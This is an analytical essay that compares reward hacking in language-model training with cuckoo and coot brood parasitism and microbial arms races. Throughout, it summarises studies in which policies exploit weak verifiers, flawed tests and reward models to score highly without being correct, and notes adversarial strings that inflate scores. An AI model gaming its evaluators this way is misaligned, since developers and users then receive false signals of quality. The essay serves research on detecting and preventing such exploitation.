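American coots fit the comparison better than cuckoos because they often lay in each other's nests. UC Santa Cruz's *Coots can count* (2003) reports that Bruce Lyon found parasitic eggs in 41% of the more than 400 nests he studied over four years in British Columbia. Most of these eggs came from females with nests of their own, often next-door neighbors. *A machine learning approach to facilitate parasitic egg identification* reports 365 species of brood parasite, about 70% of which lay in the nests of their own species.

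A coot host has to judge each egg rather than identify a bad kind of bird, just as a developer has to judge each answer rather than identify a bad policy. Coots bury some foreign eggs and move others to poor incubation positions, where they hatch late and the chicks are more likely to die. Lyon suggests that coots move the eggs they are less sure about, which resembles giving a doubtful answer less weight in training. The comparison is imperfect because a parasitic coot egg is an ordinary coot egg in the wrong nest, while a false answer is false wherever it appears.

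### Who sets the incentives

A cuckoo has to deceive other birds to reproduce. A policy has no offspring, and its developers decide what training rewards. Permanent conflict between cuckoos and warblers is therefore not evidence that the same must hold for developers and policies. Biology fixes the mimic's stake in the tug-of-war model, but a developer can reduce the policy's stake by capping the reward or stopping training earlier.

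Unlike a cuckoo, the policy can often earn its reward honestly, by doing the task. If the task is impossible, perhaps because a necessary file is missing, an exploit may be the only way to earn any reward. Developers can change that by letting the policy report the problem and rewarding the report if they confirm it is true.

Computer simulations of evolution resemble policy optimization against a reward model more closely than wild cuckoos do. A programmer writes a fitness function, which scores the simulated organisms and so determines which ones reproduce. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) describes how organisms evolve to satisfy a badly written function in unintended ways. Exploitation therefore doesn't require an opponent with interests of its own. Researchers often fix the problem by revising the function and running the simulation again, and they may lose little more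 than time. Developers can likewise revise a reward model and retrain before release, but after release their mistakes affect users.

### How fast each side learns

A host either keeps a cuckoo egg or throws it out, and a rejection doesn't show whether the color or the spots gave the egg away. If hosts accept one type of egg 50% of the time and another 55% of the time, a researcher would need nearly 1,600 eggs of each type for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. A reward model that scores two answers 0.50 and 0.55 reveals the difference after scoring each answer once. The decades that cuckoos take to improve their mimicry therefore don't indicate how long a reward model will withstand optimization.

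A policy can learn to exploit its reward quickly even without graded scores. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace digits according to given rules, using a verifier that only passed or failed each answer. The verifier checked just the last two digits, and the prompt included a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After 20 rounds, 99.4% of answers to test prompts passed, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made the exploit easy and included examples of it in earlier training, so this speed isn't typical.

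Viruses that infect single-celled algae are closer to a policy in how fast they adapt. *Genomic data reveal links between demography and adaptation in experimental host-virus coevolution* (The Molecular Ecologist, 2019) explains that parasites like these usually have shorter generations and much larger populations than their hosts. They can therefore adapt faster, but if the hosts evolve resistance, the parasite population collapses and loses the advantage of size. A policy, by contrast, can produce as many answers after developers block an exploit as it could before.

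### Errors that leave no trace

Natural selection acts against warblers that fail to recognize cuckoo eggs, but nothing comparable happens to a reward model. Long use is therefore no evidence that a reward model has become hard to fool.

Moya and colleagues prove that a training log can't show whether the verifier has accepted wrong answers if the log contains only what the verifier and the policy supply. Two worlds can have the same prompts, policy and verifier, yet every accepted answer is correct in the first and some are wrong in the second. Training doesn't use this difference, so it produces the same logs with the same probabilities in both worlds, even if the logs record gradients and probabilities in more detail. Any alarm that detects the wrong answers in the second world must therefore go off equally often in the first, where it is false.

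The developer needs outside evidence, as with an error that a whole ensemble shares. Moya and colleagues get this evidence from audits, checking whether individual accepted answers are correct. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer and correcting the training accordingly led to 97.2% correct answers, while auditing a random quarter led to 95.2%. However, these audits were never wrong, and the model had only half a billion parameters.

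The biological comparison holds if we imagine a keeper who inspects a sample of nests and breeds from the warblers that recognized the cuckoo's egg. The warblers' defenses could then improve as they do in the wild, but only while the keeper continued inspecting nests and selecting which birds to breed.

### One evaluator or many

Egg signatures protect drongos from cuckoos because they vary between females, so no single forged egg matches every clutch. A training run, by contrast, often has only one evaluator, so an exploit that works once may work for the rest of the run.

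In *Greater Phage Genotypic Diversity Constrains Arms-Race Coevolution*, Castledine, Sierocinski and colleagues (2022) note that whether bacteria or phages, the viruses that infect them, have the advantage depends greatly on how much each side varies relative to the other. This suggests a more general problem with the comparison, because only the policy varies when the reward model is frozen.

Developers could change this, because evaluators differ. The eight public reward models that Liu and colleagues tested ranked the good answer above the exploit in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, and each had its own weak spots. One of them ranked the good answer higher in only 21% of the pairs in one category. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories, so size didn't solve the problem.

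In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Policies trained against a Skywork model learned to write elaborate but faulty reasoning, while policies trained against a Qwen model learned to avoid errors by writing almost nothing. Varied evaluators should help most when their biases are opposed, as these are, but Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy against both.

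### Freezing, restoring and replacing

A host inherits its recognition system and cannot replace it. Developers can restore an old policy or discard a reward model altogether, so they may be able to escape a situation that would be an evolutionary dead end for birds.

Microbes are again a closer match, because researchers can freeze some hosts and pathogens at several stages of an arms race, revive them later and test each population against opponents from its past and future. The Molecular Ecologist's *It takes all the sequencing you can do* (2019) calls these time-shift experiments. They correspond to testing policies saved at different times against earlier and later reward models.

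Developers can also replace the reward model with a program that checks the result, whereas a warbler has no equivalent test for whether an egg is its own. An exact check would end the arms race for that task, but many automatic checks are inexact and so are still proxies. *SpecBench* (2026), for example, compares coding agents on visible and held-out tests. Nearly all the models, strong and weak, passed the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests.

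### Limits on mimicry

Cuckoo finches can't produce every egg that would fool a prinia. According to *Genetic architecture facilitates then constrains adaptation in a host-parasite coevolutionary arms race*, females inherit their egg type only from their mothers, so they can't combine useful traits from two parents. This probably stops them from matching the olive-green eggs that some prinias lay. Prinias inherit egg traits from both parents and can therefore produce new combinations.

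Mimicry may stall in birds for reasons like this, but that is no reason to expect it to stall in language models, which developers keep replacing with more capable ones. Wang and Huang (2026) conjecture in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that beyond some level of capability, a model would start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate. Their argument is only partial, and it assumes that more capable models produce more complex work, which a fixed evaluator judges less well.

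*Visual complexity of egg patterns predicts egg rejection according to Weber's law* (Dixit, Apostol and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which prinias responded to relative differences in complexity. The birds would notice the difference between complexity scores of 10 and 15 more easily than between 100 and 105. There is a loose parallel with people judging answers: if they judge this way, they will miss more in complicated ones. But the finding comes from 119 nests with only 19 rejections, and nobody has shown that reward models or their human judges follow the same rule.

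The evidence on capability is mixed. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports on policies with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on medical questions against a weak verifier. As training went on, a separate panel of judges rejected a growing share of the points that the verifier had newly awarded. This share rose by about 25 percentage points at all three sizes, although the larger policies gave better answers overall. In *SpecBench*, more capable models had a smaller gap between visible and held-out tests, but even the best had one.

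These results are compatible because a more capable policy can get better at both the task and exploiting the evaluator, whereas a cuckoo that gets better at mimicry does its host no good. As policies become more capable, the bird comparison therefore overstates how likely exploits are to reach a limit and leaves out improvements in task performance.

### Is the policy an adversary?

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, sets out the adversarial view. It distinguishes a main system from the helper models that developers use to train or check it. A reward model is a helper whose score the main system is trained to raise, so the main system has a strong incentive to exploit it. A system that only learns to imitate examples has little such incentive. The article rates the risk of exploitation as high for RLHF and low to medium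 for imitation, but calls these ratings subjective.

This argument doesn't require the policy to intend anything. FAR.AI allows that the adversary may be a fairly simple training algorithm, and that the optimization process can "try" to exploit a helper even if the model does not. A weak attacker can also beat a strong system. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in 97% of games, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. On this view, developers should assume that a reward model has exploitable errors even when ordinary tests find none. People can correct a reward model during training, but an exploit may spread faster than they can respond, or mislead them as well.

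The same view appears in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026). In its min–max account of iterated RLHF, "adversary" is just the name for the policy that scores highest under the current reward model.

*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) provides the best evidence that the policy itself learns something adversarial. Models trained on programming problems with flawed tests became better at judging whether a solution was correct, and at predicting whether the tests would accept it, before exploitation became common. These abilities predicted how much a model would later exploit the tests. When some loopholes were closed, models moved to others. An accurate reward suppressed exploitation, but exploitation quickly returned when the flawed tests were restored. Suppressing the related patterns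 in a model's activations reduced exploitation and left most of its coding ability intact.

These results call for caution because other language models scored the abilities, with human spot checks, and asking a model about a loophole may prompt reasoning it wouldn't otherwise use. But the evidence from intervening on activations is harder to dismiss.

The opposing view is that most reward hacking is faulty generalization. The policy does what training rewards, and the fault lies in the rewards. It does not need to be hostile for scores to go wrong once it leaves the range where the evaluator is reliable. Wang and colleagues consider leaving that range a key trigger of reward hacking.

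The strongest argument against the comparison is that the policy can obtain any number of scores from the reward model, but the reward model can't generate new facts about what people want. Suppose a policy finds an unusual shortcut that some users would welcome and others would consider cheating. Making the reward model harder to exploit won't settle whether the shortcut is acceptable. Someone has to decide, and that decision has to reach the training process. Developers who think only in terms of attack and defense may neglect simpler measures, such as labeling unfamiliar answers, having reward models report their uncertainty, and fixing broken tests.

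The two views largely agree on the mechanism but differ over how far to trust a reward model on answers that nobody has checked. Because optimization selects for answers with inflated scores, FAR.AI is right to be wary even of a policy with no aims. Faulty generalization better explains why the errors exist, and it points more directly to the missing information. The case for calling the policy itself an adversary depends on whether learning to exploit one evaluator helps it exploit the next. The results of Beigi, Jin and Huang suggest that it can, at least on programming tasks.

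### Contracts and adversarial examples

Economists have their own model for this kind of problem, in which a principal pays an agent under an incomplete contract. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield with applying it to reward models in 2019. Wang and Huang's version builds on Holmström and Milgrom's 1991 result that agents shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to ones that are easy to measure.

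Let $w_i$ be how much the designers value quality $i$, and $r_i$ how much the evaluator rewards it, with $r_i = 0$ if the evaluator doesn't measure it. Wang and Huang define a distortion index:

$$D_i = \lambda\,\frac{r_i}{w_i} + (1-\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ is the degree to which the evaluator's rewards, rather than the designers' aims, drive the policy's behavior. Suppose designers give accuracy and tone a weight of 1 each, but the evaluator gives tone a weight of 2 and ignores accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the index is 1.5 for tone and 0.5 for accuracy. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, the policy puts 90% of its effort into tone, whereas the designers would want 50%.

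The contract model explains simple neglect, which the comparison with parasitism doesn't. A policy may stop testing its code on unusual inputs because nothing rewards the testing, even if it disguises nothing. The contract model also suggests why agents with many tools are hard to evaluate. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools need 55 checks and 20 tools need 210.

Wang and Huang overstate their result when they conclude that distortion is inevitable whenever an evaluation has fewer dimensions than quality. A single score has only one dimension, but it would cause no distortion if it weighted every quality exactly as the designers do. Their proof assumes that some qualities earn no reward, which is common in practice but not mathematically necessary.

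The contract model also covers a single period with a fixed evaluator, apart from the conjectures about more capable models. It doesn't describe exploits that grow more like good answers over several rounds, or an evaluator that learns the wrong standard because its early examples already contained exploits. Cuckoos and warblers are most useful as a model in those situations.

The other rival comparison comes from computer security. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model fail. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a security researcher shows a photograph of a cat that a classifier labels as guacamole because of changes too small for people to notice. He says the field has produced about 9,000 papers in ten years with very limited progress. In one case, changing a single character in the code for testing a published defense cut the model's accuracy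 under attack to 5%. He advises alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples.

Adversarial examples show that a model can have serious errors even if it has never faced an adversary. Following the gradient of the score is a practical way to search for these errors, and it has no equivalent in parasitism. Training reward models on adversarial examples can also help. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that policies trained with reward models hardened this way outperformed those trained with the original ones.

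A reward model can resist adversarial strings and still be unsafe to optimize against. Tiwari and colleagues searched for strings of up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The strings raised a small Skywork model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95 but lowered the Qwen model's from 0.66 to 0.44. Yet it was the policy trained against the Qwen model that learned to write almost nothing. During policy training, rewards rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%. Low accuracy alone proves little, because the policy was small and the problems came from a hard mathematics contest, but the rewards rose without a matching improvement in accuracy.

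The inserted strings were unnatural text, whereas the policy changed its whole way of answering. Cuckoos are the better model for the policy's kind of search, because an exploit has to be an answer that the policy can learn to produce, just as a cuckoo's egg has to be one that a cuckoo can lay and that will hatch. Developers should therefore test a reward model by training a policy against it, as well as by inserting strings.
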